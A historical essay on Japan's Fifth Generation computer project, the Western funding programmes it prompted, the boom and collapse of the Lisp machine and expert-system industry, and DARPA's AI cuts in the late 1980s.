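# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project and the AI Winter of the Late 1980s

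## What Japan announced and how the alarm raised money abroad

The Fifth Generation project, officially called Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS), was a Japanese national research programme, begun in 1982, to build computers that could reason. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched and funded it, and a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), ran it with researchers lent by Japanese computer makers. The announcement alarmed scientists, companies and officials in the West, and by the end of 1983 the United States, Britain and the European Community all had large computing programmes under way or in preparation. The market for AI products collapsed before the end of the decade. Historians usually date the slump that followed, the best known of the so-called AI winters, from 1987 to about 1993.

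Accounts of this period often say that hype about Japan raised money, the money fed a boom, and the boom ended in a bust. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The link between alarm and money is fairly easy to check, because the people who wanted the money had to ask for it in writing.

### MITI's plan

"Fifth generation" referred to the four generations of hardware that came before: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips with very large numbers of components. MITI began to study what should come next in the 1970s, and in 1979 it gave a Japanese computing centre a three-year contract to develop the idea with industry and universities. The planners presented the result to an international audience in Tokyo in October 1981. According to *Generation Gap*, a British magazine article of the time, ICOT started on 14 April 1982 with £330 million to spend over ten years.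 Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, chose 40 researchers, none over 35.

The schedule allowed three years for basic research, four to build the parts, and three to assemble a working prototype. The planners bet on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, rather than spelling out the steps as in most languages. For example, a program might contain the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cara's, and the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. When asked for Cara's grandparent, the computer looks for a person who satisfies the rule and finds Ann. The best-known logic programming language, Prolog, grew out of work by Alain Colmerauer in France and Robert Kowalski in Britain.

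Running such a program means searching for a proof, and each use of a rule counts as one logical inference. A search often has many independent branches, so in principle many processors can explore them at once, which linked this kind of programming to parallel hardware. ICOT measured the speed of its machines in inferences per second. Gaines reported the early targets in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* in 1984. The first machine, with a single processor, was to reach 30,000 inferences per second, and a parallel machine was eventually to reach a billion. An American planning document of 1983 gave the speed of the logic machines then in use as about 10,000 inferences per second.

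In Gaines's account, the trade ministry wanted the project because factories would soon make more chips than offices and laboratories could absorb, and only the consumer market was big enough to take the rest. Consumers would buy computers only if they could use them without training, which is why the plan included speech, pictures and stored expertise. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who became the project's most vocal Western interpreter, remembered a motive closer to pride. In an oral history that the Computer History Museum (2013) published, he said the Japanese were tired of being called imitators and chose Prolog partly because it was not Lisp.

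Lisp was the main language of American AI research. It handles lists of symbols rather than columns of numbers, and it ran slowly on most computers of the 1970s. Engineers therefore designed the Lisp machine, a single-user computer whose circuits helped with Lisp's bookkeeping, such as checking each item's data type. Symbolics, LMI and Xerox sold them, though in 1984 Gaines still described the market as small and specialist.

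Both camps hoped to run expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. The standard example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections. A rule in its style might be that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, does not hold the Gram stain, and grows without oxygen, it is probably *Bacteroides*. The program starts with the question of which organism caused the infection, finds the rules that could answer it, and checks their conditions by asking the doctor or applying other rules. Feigenbaum's colleagues later removed the medical rules and kept the reasoning program, under the name EMYCIN, so that other people could add their own rules. By Feigenbaum's account, he and a colleague, Penny Nii, used it to build a good program for diagnosing lung disease within a month.

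### What the planners promised and what the West heard

ICOT stated its purpose loosely. Gaines quotes the institute as aiming at "knowledge processing systems" that would draw on the latest research in chips, software and AI, for the benefit of all humankind. Its near-term commitments were much more modest, mainly the inference machines and the tools to program them. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of AI's booms in America, adds that the plan included no commercial products and no scheme to dominate the world economy.

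Some of the exaggeration came from the Japanese planners themselves. Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired the project's main committee, wrote that the new systems would improve until they were as intelligent as a human being. He also expected them to take over physical labour and to eliminate "distortions in values". These were hopes, not items on ICOT's schedule, but a journalist could alarm people just by quoting them accurately.

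Western coverage also turned the hopes into a delivery date. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, a book review from August 1983, said that if all went to schedule, 40 researchers would introduce machines capable of intelligent reasoning in ten years. Much of the press, as Gaines complained, also treated two separate MITI projects as one. The other project, which started in January 1982, aimed to build a conventional supercomputer that could do ten billion arithmetic operations a second. It directly challenged American makers such as Cray, while the Fifth Generation machines had no existing market to compete in. Readers who took the two for one project could easily conclude that a thinking computer faster than a Cray was due in about 1992.

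Sources disagree even about the size of the project. Garvey gives a planned budget of $500 million, which roughly matches the British figure, but Feigenbaum remembered about $1 billion.

### The book and its author's interests

Feigenbaum had seen the plan early and gave an invited keynote at the Tokyo conference, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, he then returned home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck turned the lectures into a book, *The Fifth Generation*. The next year they published a version in a computer magazine under the same title (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984). It opens with the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on knowledge as power, and the rest of their case builds on that idea.

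Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that computers were making knowledge a more important source of wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so it had to pursue the knowledge industry, and whoever led that industry would become the dominant industrial power. They warned that the United States risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society", and called for a large, concentrated American project in response, which they considered essential to national defence. The middle of their argument is weak, because Japan's need for a knowledge industry is little evidence that 40 young engineers could create one in a decade.

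The book sold about 500,000 copies by Feigenbaum's count, including an unauthorised Chinese edition. Senator Bingaman of New Mexico and his staff came to ask him whether America was falling behind, and Feigenbaum testified before a House committee.

Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest in the answer. In 1980 he had helped to found IntelliGenetics, later IntelliCorp, which came to sell software for building expert systems. He was also a founder of Teknowledge, which was set up to turn EMYCIN into a product. Both firms later won work under Strategic Computing, the American military programme described below. This conflict of interest was hardly a secret, and it probably explains less than it seems to, because his group had been promoting the power of stored knowledge well before there was a company to profit from it. He said openly that he wanted the book to reach the senators, representatives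 and officials who would have to fund AI.

Garvey argues from this episode that a threat can raise money for AI research when promises no longer can. AI's founders had raised money in the 1950s and 1960s with promises such as a computer chess champion within ten years. When the promises failed, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut its support in the early 1970s. Officials who no longer believed American researchers' claims that thinking machines were near might still worry that Japan would build them first. In a later article, Garvey extends the argument to governments across the developed world, which believed the American experts and funded their own AI projects.

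### Doubts at the time

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT criticised Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He pointed out, as Garvey later did, that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had written that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Leaders of American AI had thus described Japan's great ambition as nearly achieved a quarter of a century before Japan announced it. Weizenbaum expected some remarkable Japanese hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and he thought the chances of real judgment or understanding were very dim. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also announced "other compelling reasons" besides defence for an American project, but he could find none in the forty pages that followed.

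Feigenbaum and McCorduck exchanged letters with Weizenbaum in the same journal that December. They answered with jokes and said that one of their more mocked predictions, a robot companion for the old, was meant as satire. They did not address the technical objections.

John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, was friendlier and more specific. His review ran in the magazine *Reason* in April 1984, and researchers could already read it in a newsgroup post, Haddad's *fifth generation* (1984). McCarthy had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted the rest because common-sense reasoning needed fundamental discoveries, which nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on the problem, he was told that no one was. He also did not want an American copy of the project. He thought the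 Apollo programme had worked because its planners could foresee the work through to the end, and that a similar plan would be a disaster in a field where nobody knew which research would matter. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for grants.

McCarthy's forecast holds up well today, but it was advice about how to spend money, and the review appeared four months after Congress had approved the American programme. In the same year, Gaines asked whether AI was repeating the pattern of the 1960s and 1970s, when it was oversold and then suffered a backlash.

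### Dates and documents

Garvey writes that the United States responded to the book "within months". He is referring to Strategic Computing and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies. He also names Britain's Alvey Programme and ESPRIT, the European Community's joint programme in information technology. The table lists his figures beside the earliest step that can be dated.

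| Programme | Sum given by Garvey | Earliest dated step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCC | none | meeting of industry leaders, early 1982 |
| Strategic Computing | $1 billion over ten years | proposed inside DARPA, autumn 1981; in writing, September 1982 |
| Alvey | $500 million | workshop at Abingdon, January 1982 |
| ESPRIT | $1.5 billion over five years | described in print by November 1983 |

At least three of the four were under way before the book came out, so it cannot have started them. The Tokyo conference of October 1981 could have, and there is strong evidence that it did in Britain. A British government mission attended the conference and considered joining the Japanese project, but concluded that Britain would do better to imitate it. Keliher's thesis on the origins of the Alvey policy lists the people who met at Abingdon three months after the conference and the programme they proposed.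 In July 1982 a minister told Parliament that Britain supported "Fifth Generation" subjects in a rather fragmentary way, and that he had therefore appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom (Hansard, 1982).

That committee reported in October 1982. Its chairman, Alvey (1983), says in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* that the government set it up in response to the Japanese programme. In the official statement of April 1983, recorded in Hansard (1983), the minister said that the information technology industry had asked for the committee out of concern about overseas competition in general. Both accounts can be true, since an industry that was already losing ground had good reason to cite the Japanese programme. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives the fund as £350 million, which is about the same as Garvey's figure of $500 million at 1983 exchange rates. Only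 £200 million of it came from the government, and companies were to provide the rest.

MCC was also a response to Japan, but its members paid for it, so it is a poor example of alarm raising public money. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, was alarmed by the Fifth Generation plan and wrote to the heads of American computer companies. Partly because of him, William Norris of Control Data called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando early in 1982. The consortium they formed worked on chip packaging, software, computer-aided design and computer architecture. Many of them did not want government funds because of the red tape attached. Something like MCC might well have formed without the Fifth Generation plan, because they were already worried that Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade.

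ESPRIT is the least certain case. Garvey says that Strategic Computing's massive budget inspired it, but his source for ESPRIT's $1.5 billion is a magazine article from November 1983, a month before Congress approved the American programme. European planners may have heard what DARPA was asking for, but their own plans were clearly well advanced by then. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven argues for a more direct Japanese influence. He writes that European companies and universities had hardly any contact across borders before the Tokyo conference, and that the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research rather than on its budget. His evaluation is sympathetic to the project, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

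Strategic Computing was the largest American programme and is the best documented. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted a large increase in funding because he thought that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ripe for progress after a lean decade. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling the Fifth Generation project, though the timing seems to have been a coincidence. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and cited competition with Japan to justify the amount. The Japanese, he wrote, planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, the last part of computing in which America still led.

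As Garvey says, a threat replaced a promise in the request for funds, and this happened before Feigenbaum and McCorduck had published any of their book. But Cooper wanted a case that would persuade the Pentagon and Congress, and he pressed Kahn for military uses. By the second draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, although Kahn still described the work as a fifth generation activity. DARPA's final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), dated 28 October, requested about $600 million over five years. Its executive summary makes the case with a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles, and does not mention Japan.

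Events in Congress suggest that alarm about Japan still mattered, though the final plan alone would suggest otherwise. In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA looked indifferent to the Japanese threat, and recommended giving him substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong track. Cooper later admitted that he had nonetheless held up the Japanese as the arch-enemy in private talks with members of Congress, and had gone to Japan to collect material for the purpose. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

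The book probably had its effect in Congress. Feigenbaum says it had a "huge influence" on Strategic Computing because it got congressional staffs behind the programme, and the part about the staffs fits the record. The book helped to sell an existing plan to people who were already worried about Japanese cars and chips. Nobody can say how much smaller the budget would have been without it. The Reagan administration was raising defence spending steeply in those years, and a well-connected agency with a list of new weapons might have been well funded anyway.

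Not all of the new money went to AI. Of the $50 million planned for the first year, DARPA allotted $26 million to the technology base, which covered chips and computer architecture as well as AI, and $6 million to the military applications. Another $16 million was for infrastructure, which included networks, chip-making services and equipment for researchers. The first item on the infrastructure timeline was the purchase of Lisp machines.

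## How the Lisp machine and expert-system business rose and fell

DARPA could plan to buy Lisp machines in 1983 because two small companies were already making them. Both came out of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1980 and sold a computer that its designers had first built for their own use. Sales grew very fast until 1986. By the end of 1987, one company was bankrupt and the other was losing money as its sales shrank. Expert-system firms got into trouble at about the same time, but for partly different reasons, and most lasted longer.

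### Why Lisp needed its own computer

Lisp stores almost everything, including its own programs, as lists. Each link in a list holds two addresses, one for the current item and one for the next link. Many AI researchers of the 1970s worked on the PDP-10, a large machine from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) that handled data in 36-bit words. Two 18-bit addresses fit into one word, but 18 bits can distinguish only 262,144 locations. A Lisp program and its data therefore had to fit into little more than a million bytes, which was too small for a large expert system. Many people also shared each PDP-10, so one demanding program slowed everyone else down.

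Lisp programs made ordinary computers do extra work. A Fortran programmer declares in advance what type of value a variable holds, such as a whole number, so the computer can add two whole numbers with a single instruction. A Lisp variable can hold any type of value, so an ordinary computer needs extra instructions to check the types before adding. Lisp programs also create new lists as they run, and the system has to find and reclaim the memory of lists that are no longer in use, which is called garbage collection.

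Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway began designing Lisp machine hardware at MIT in 1974. In the original 32-bit design, four bits of each word recorded the type of the data and the other 28 held the data itself. The company Symbolics kept these tags in its later 36-bit machines, whose processors read them directly and blocked illegal operations. It also added instructions that only a garbage collector would use. *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, compares the code for a short factorial program. The PDP-10 needed 16 instructions and 576 bits, and the MIT machine needed 10 instructions and 160 bits.

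Each user also had a whole computer to themselves, with a mouse, windows and tools for correcting a program while it ran. Russell Noftsker, the first chief executive of Symbolics, estimated that a Lisp programmer was ten times as productive on a Lisp machine, though he had a commercial interest in the machines.

Makers of general-purpose chips spread their design costs over a huge number of buyers, while makers of Lisp machines had a few thousand at most. Ordinary processors therefore improved faster for the money. Once ordinary computers had enough memory and speed to run Lisp tolerably, most customers had little reason to pay extra for a Lisp machine. The best Lisp machines were still faster in 1988, but a Symbolics system cost between $36,000 and $125,000 that year, while a Sun workstation good enough for developing Lisp programs started at $14,000 and could do other work as well.

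Personal computers took the low end of the market. Gold Hill released a $495 version of Lisp for the PC in 1984 and had sold more than 6,000 copies by 1986. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991), a Symbolics engineer's defence of Lisp machines, admits that standardisation and newer processor designs had led many people to dismiss them. By the late 1990s, an ordinary DEC computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of Symbolics' own chips.

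### Symbolics and LMI

The MIT group agreed that there was a market but split over how to serve it. Greenblatt helped found Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and wanted to pay for its growth out of sales. Most of the others joined Noftsker at Symbolics, which took venture capital early. LMI built its machines by hand and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. By then it had taken outside money after all, and Texas Instruments had bought a quarter of the company that August. By the end of 1984 Texas Instruments had tired of LMI's manufacturing problems and decided to make Lisp machines itself, using LMI's design under licence. It soon agreed to sell 400 of them to another MIT laboratory, at prices that neither LMI nor Symbolics could match.

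Symbolics did much better at first. It released a reworked version of the MIT machine in 1981, then a new design, the 3600, and sold shares to the public in November 1984. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, puts the whole market for Lisp machines at $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of it ($116 million), LMI 13% ($26 million), Texas Instruments 12% ($24 million), and Xerox 9% ($18 million), which leaves $16 million for everyone else. These shares come from a magazine article of August 1986, so they cannot be full-year results. The Symbolics figure is still well supported, because the company's revenue for the fiscal year that ended that summer was about $114 million.

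Phillips also says that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, or about 19% a year. At that rate, a company has to sell 23% more machines each year to keep its revenue level. Revenue of $116 million corresponds to about 830 machines at the old price and 2,900 at the new one. These counts are rough, because some of the revenue came from services and Symbolics sold several models. But Symbolics could not plausibly have found 2,900 new buyers a year, since an industry newsletter counted only about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world in 1988, from all makers. The newsletter also suggested that there might be fewer experienced Lisp programmers than machines.

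Its accounts show what happened instead. Graylin and colleagues give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Symbolics's product sales fell by 45% in two years, while its income from training and consulting doubled. In the summer quarter of 1986 the company lost $18.1 million after special charges, and it then laid off 160 people, or 17% of its staff. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, blamed a sudden rush by expert-system companies to rewrite their tools in C, a language that ran on almost any computer. It reported Symbolics's reply that programmers would lose a lot of time by working without Lisp's garbage collection. That was true, but many of them were evidently willing to accept it. A May 1988 article in an engineering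 newspaper, which Horton (1988) copied into a newsgroup post, reported six losing quarters in a row.

Symbolics also made expensive mistakes. It designed its own monitors because nobody sold the kind its engineers wanted, and it delivered its main new products one to two years late. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Perhaps its worst mistake was laying off the programmers who were writing a Lisp for ordinary computers, in 1983. They helped found Lucid, which put Lisp on Sun and Apollo workstations.

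LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Investors had put about $40 million into it. Tech Monitor reported that Gigamos, a Montreal firm, outbid Symbolics and Data General and bought the assets for $3.25 million.

Better technology did not save the other makers either. In March 1988 Texas Instruments announced a Macintosh fitted with its own Lisp processor, priced at $15,000 to $25,000. It ran about two and a half times as fast as the $40,000 machine the company had introduced in 1984, so it offered four to seven times as much speed per dollar. Texas Instruments still gave up its Lisp machines in 1991. Xerox had closed its Lisp subsidiary in 1989, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

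### Why expert systems disappointed buyers

The price of hardware explains only part of the trouble with expert systems, since several of them soon ran on cheaper computers. One of the successes, the Authorizer's Assistant, illustrates the rest. American Express hired Inference, a Californian company, in 1986 to build the program, which helped staff decide whether to approve a credit-card purchase. Inference supplied its shell, an expert system without the specialist rules, and ran it on a Symbolics machine. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months, or about 20 rules a week. Phillips reports that the gain in productivity alone gave American Express a yearly return of 45% to 67% on its investment.

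American Express staff made one narrow kind of decision over and over, so even a small improvement justified a lot of work. The same was true of DEC, whose XCON program worked out valid combinations of parts for its VAX computers. Many other buyers probably had no such repeated decision to improve, but they faced the same work. Someone had to interview specialists, who often could not explain how they reached a decision, turn their answers into rules, and revise the rules whenever the business changed.

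The vendors badly underestimated how much help customers would need to build expert systems. They expected to sell a shell as a finished product and have the customer's computer department fill it in after a little training. IntelliCorp, which Feigenbaum had helped found, ran apprenticeships for customers of its $60,000 shell, KEE, but most of the successful systems still came from IntelliCorp's own engineers or from customers working closely with them.

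Lisp also made expert systems hard to fit into a company's existing computing. An expert system that advises on loans or stock needs the company's own records, which were in databases maintained by programs written in other languages. The computer department had to write software to link the two, and this required people who knew Lisp, who were scarce and expensive. Most departments also preferred to deal with one or two hardware makers and did not want a Xerox or Symbolics machine that only one program used.

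Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use. This may be too harsh. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimated that 70 to 80% of the 500 largest American companies were using AI "to varying degrees" in about 1993, though that phrase could include companies running a single small program.

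Most vendors kept their customers happy by doing the work for them. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge earned half its revenue from services and only a quarter from software. Carnegie Group, a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon University, got 90% of its revenue from custom work in 1986. Service work was a respectable business, but it could grow only as fast as the firm hired people. Venture capitalists had invested in the hope of a product that cost almost nothing to copy, and they pressed for more products.

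Prices for those products were falling too. Palladian, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released a planning program for manufacturers in 1987 at $136,000 a copy. That same year it sold the product to Carnegie Group for $30,000, less than a quarter of the price of one copy. By 1990 Carnegie was selling a PC version for $4,000. Another company sold a simple shell for $99.

### What the software firms earned, and which survived

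Expert systems brought in about $74 million in 1985, and forecasters in 1986 expected $800 million for 1990. Their 1990 forecasts for AI as a whole ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was around $400 million. Phillips warns that even reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year, no doubt partly because people disagreed about what to count as AI. Still, the forecasts for AI as a whole were five to thirty times actual revenue, and differing definitions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

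Software sales did not collapse as hardware sales did. According to the Commerce Department, the revenue of AI vendors more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. North American spending on expert systems reached about $350 million in 1993. Roughly half of that went on systems that companies developed in-house, and $150 million went to specialist vendors. But the vendors were not profitable. Four of the larger ones, all publicly traded, lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993.

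Companies that survived usually did so by leaving the Lisp machine. Inference moved its shell to almost every common type of computer and relied on consulting income from 1988 to 1990. Two French programmers and a former Apple marketing man started Neuron Data in 1984. The company wrote its shell in C for the Macintosh and eventually had more than 10,000 licensees. A group at LMI that made software for controlling industrial processes left in 1986 to form Gensym, which outlived LMI and went public in 1996.

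Phillips's own history of Teknowledge does not support her argument that the companies that abandoned Lisp early did better. She counts Teknowledge among the slow ones, but it announced at the end of 1985 that it would switch to C, before any other major expert-system company, and in 1988 it lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. IntelliCorp stayed with Lisp longer and made a profit of almost $1 million in 1989, although that was its last profitable year. Moving to ordinary computers made expert systems cheaper to run and easier to connect, but customers still needed someone to write the rules.

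### How much the alarm about Japan added

Inference dates from 1979, and Symbolics, LMI and IntelliCorp from 1980, all before the Tokyo conference of October 1981, so alarm about Japan cannot have started this business. The dates do allow that it made the business bigger. Carnegie Group appeared in 1983, and Palladian, Gold Hill and Neuron Data in 1984. IntelliCorp raised $9 million from the public in December 1983, the year of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book.

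Phillips thinks the book gave journalists something to report about intelligent machines that they believed was real, and that the coverage brought in customers and investors. She also says that many companies bought Symbolics machines because of the hype and then did not know what to do with them. This seems plausible, but nobody has separated the book's effect from the general excitement about computers. *Time* had already named the computer its "Machine of the Year" in January 1983. Investors' enthusiasm was also less steady than Japanese hype alone would suggest. In February 1985 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that AI was out of favour with venture capitalists, but in August it listed AI among the likeliest areas for fast growth.

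Government purchases are easier to count. In March 1984 DARPA approved an order for 30 Symbolics machines for $2,759,325, or about $92,000 each after a large discount. Its purchasing programme for Strategic Computing eventually bought 83 machines from Symbolics, ten from Texas Instruments, five from Xerox and one from LMI. These 99 machines were about 1.4% of the 7,000 Lisp machines in the world in 1988. By the end of 1985 the programme had allocated just over $8 million. A mid-1985 estimate put annual sales of Lisp hardware at $85 million, so even if DARPA had spent it all that year, its share would have been under 10%. The Good Science Project, in a later account of the programme, calls DARPA's demand a substantial part of the market but gives no figure. That may be true of 1984, when the market was smaller, but it is hard to defend for the market's peak.

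The share of sales that depended indirectly on government was certainly larger, because universities and defence contractors also bought machines with money from military research contracts. Noftsker said many of Symbolics' customers were researchers funded by the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Graylin and colleagues accept this and link part of the fall in sales to the programme's end. But Star Wars did not end in the 1980s, and although they say DARPA ran it, a separate Pentagon office did. They may have partly confused it with Strategic Computing.

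Phillips, too, describes the AI firms as dependent on government customers but gives no percentage. In a press release, Symbolics (1986) only listed government and defence contractors among its customers, after industrial companies and universities. The clearest figure is from 1992, when the software firm Carnegie Group lost its defence business and with it 40% of its revenue. Inference had struggled to win DARPA contracts and turned to corporate customers early, which helped it when military money became scarce.

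DARPA let its researchers choose their own equipment, and in early 1986 they began to choose Suns, which cost a third or a quarter as much as a Lisp machine even after DARPA's discount. The programme bought 23 Suns in February and had 45 on order by June. Its budget did not shrink until fiscal years 1987 and 1988, after the switch had begun, which weakens the argument that dependence on government caused the collapse. DARPA had probably made the switch easier by pressing laboratories and manufacturers to agree on a standard version of the language, Common Lisp, and requiring it on every machine the programme bought.

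Graylin and colleagues suggest another link to Japan, writing that the bubble burst once it was clear, by the late 1980s, that the Fifth Generation project had come no closer to thinking machines than the Americans had. This realization could have discouraged some later buyers, but it came too late to explain the start of the slump, since Symbolics began to lose money in the summer of 1986. ICOT was then little more than four years into its ten-year plan and was still building the parts for its prototype.

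## What Western governments cut, and why

DARPA cut its computing research twice in the late 1980s. In 1986 it had to save money because Congress and the White House were trying to reduce the federal deficit, but AI lost very little. From late 1987 a new head of its computing office cut AI because he thought the research had stalled. At about the same time, Britain turned down a large successor to the Alvey Programme for reasons that had little to do with AI, while the European Community's programme grew.

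### The deficit cuts of 1986

Spending on Strategic Computing fell below plan early. The plan called for $95 million in fiscal year 1985 and $150 million in 1986. DARPA spent only $68.2 million in 1985, largely because it had handed over its work on gallium arsenide chips to the Star Wars office.

For 1986 the administration asked for $142 million. Congress then cut military research, which cost DARPA $47.5 million. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. The Pentagon had to absorb half of the $11.7 billion in cuts due in the first year, and because Reagan exempted military personnel and Star Wars, other military programs lost more.

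DARPA merged its two computing offices in spring 1986. Their combined budget, which covered basic research and most of Strategic Computing, fell 31%, from $244.5 million in January to $169.4 million in July. The budget for all of Strategic Computing had fallen to $116 million by March, and Congress had reserved $12 million of that for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

DARPA's leaders made the shortage worse. James Tegnalia, the acting director in 1985, cared more about weapons than computers and kept taking money from the computing budget for other projects. A programme on tanks and anti-tank weapons cost $40 million in 1987, and an aerospace plane that the next director favoured cost $100 million. Some of these cuts reflected doubts about the research. Tegnalia thought DARPA was already funding too much computer vision research, and at a review in late 1985 the agency's leaders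 pressed Saul Amarel, the new head of the computing office, to clarify what Strategic Computing was for.

Strategic Computing cut AI much less than parallel computer architecture. The architecture budget fell from nearly $40 million in January 1986 to less than $25 million in August, and to $20.7 million in 1987. The AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. AI managers spread the cut evenly, so Carnegie Mellon, for example, got one self-driving vehicle instead of five. Some AI projects also suffered indirectly because they depended on parallel computers that never arrived.

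The collapse of the Lisp machine market cannot explain any of these cuts. The deficit law dates from December 1985, and Symbolics did not begin to lose money until the summer of 1986.

### Schwartz's case against the AI programme

Funding for Strategic Computing recovered to $132 million in 1988, its highest annual total, but the AI budget was already falling by then. The table gives the known figures in millions of dollars. The AI and robotics column includes DARPA's basic research as well as Strategic Computing.

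| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing, total | AI and robotics | Expert systems only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 68.2 | | |
| 1986 | 104 (without Syracuse) | | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 102.3 | 47 | |
| 1988 | 132 | | 5.2 |
| 1989 | | under 31 | |
| 1990 | under 100 | | 3 |

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, replaced Amarel in September 1987. Earlier that year, he had argued in an encyclopedia of AI that the field had found no general principles by which a system could organise itself. He wrote that expert systems worked because programmers had cleverly adapted each one to a narrow problem, so success with one was little help in building the next.

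Schwartz thought that computers were still too slow and, above all, that existing methods worked on small problems but broke down on large ones. A program that weighs ten options at each step has to consider a hundred sequences to plan two steps ahead, but a million to plan six. A faster computer adds a step or two, but planning further requires better ideas. Schwartz did not think AI was impossible, but like McCarthy, he believed that nobody could produce such ideas to order, and he compared a crash programme in AI to rowing to the moon.

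He also thought DARPA was too small to force a technology forward. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. In his view, DARPA should therefore act like a surfer waiting for a good wave, not a swimmer fighting the current. He saw such a wave in parallel computing, his own field of research.

Schwartz saw Strategic Computing as an optimistic idea that DARPA had sold to Congress during the hysteria over the Fifth Generation project. This is the most direct link between the alarm about Japan and the later cuts, and it is fairly weak. He evidently held the sales pitch against the programme, but his technical objections would have applied however DARPA had sold it.

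The evidence linking the cuts to the Lisp machine collapse is weaker still. Historians have counted the collapse among the pressures behind Schwartz's cuts, along with the slow progress of firms such as Teknowledge, and it probably did make AI easier to attack. But Schwartz is not recorded as giving it as a reason, and it was not among the questions that DARPA's leaders put to their AI managers in November 1987. The leaders asked what the field had achieved, how to measure its progress, what breakthroughs to expect in the next decade and what these would cost. Their only question about industry was how to get promising results to it quickly.

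### The researchers' replies

Carnegie Mellon's researchers knew Schwartz was coming and prepared figures on three years of progress in speech recognition, self-driving vehicles and language processing. Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led the half-hour briefing. Afterward, Schwartz told them he saw no improvement at all. When they asked what he meant, he said he had seen no new ideas. One researcher concluded that they would have failed whatever they did.

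They had a good case on speech recognition. In January 1986 their system recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, though processing took about ten times as long as the speech itself. Schwartz then raised the budget for speech research, so he seems to have been less dismissive in practice than he was in the meeting. He also increased funding for NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, partly because of the reputation of Takeo Kanade, who worked on it. Feigenbaum, whose speciality suffered most, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

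Inside DARPA, the AI programme manager Robert Simpson listed more than 80 AI systems in use or at the prototype stage. He also argued that AI was very cheap by military standards, and that the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of research. This was a fair answer to anyone who thought the money wasted, but it did not address Schwartz's objection that the methods would not scale, and Schwartz was not persuaded. Craig Fields, the senior DARPA official who had recruited Schwartz and pressed him to cut even more, eventually changed his mind and restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

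The technical results support Schwartz on expert systems and vision, where the programme missed its main goals. Speech recognition and language processing matched or exceeded what the 1983 plan had promised. Some narrow expert systems were also useful. One that tracked the readiness of the Pacific Fleet's ships did in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours.

### The contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp

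DARPA had hoped for one general shell that would serve any military project, not just narrow systems. Its target was a system with 30,000 rules that ran at 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second.

DARPA received fifty proposals for expert-system research in 1984. It chose Teknowledge to build the general tool and gave it about $1.8 million for the first two years. Lynn Conway, a senior manager of the programme, insisted on a second attempt, and IntelliCorp got about $1.3 million. A further DARPA order brought IntelliCorp $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989.

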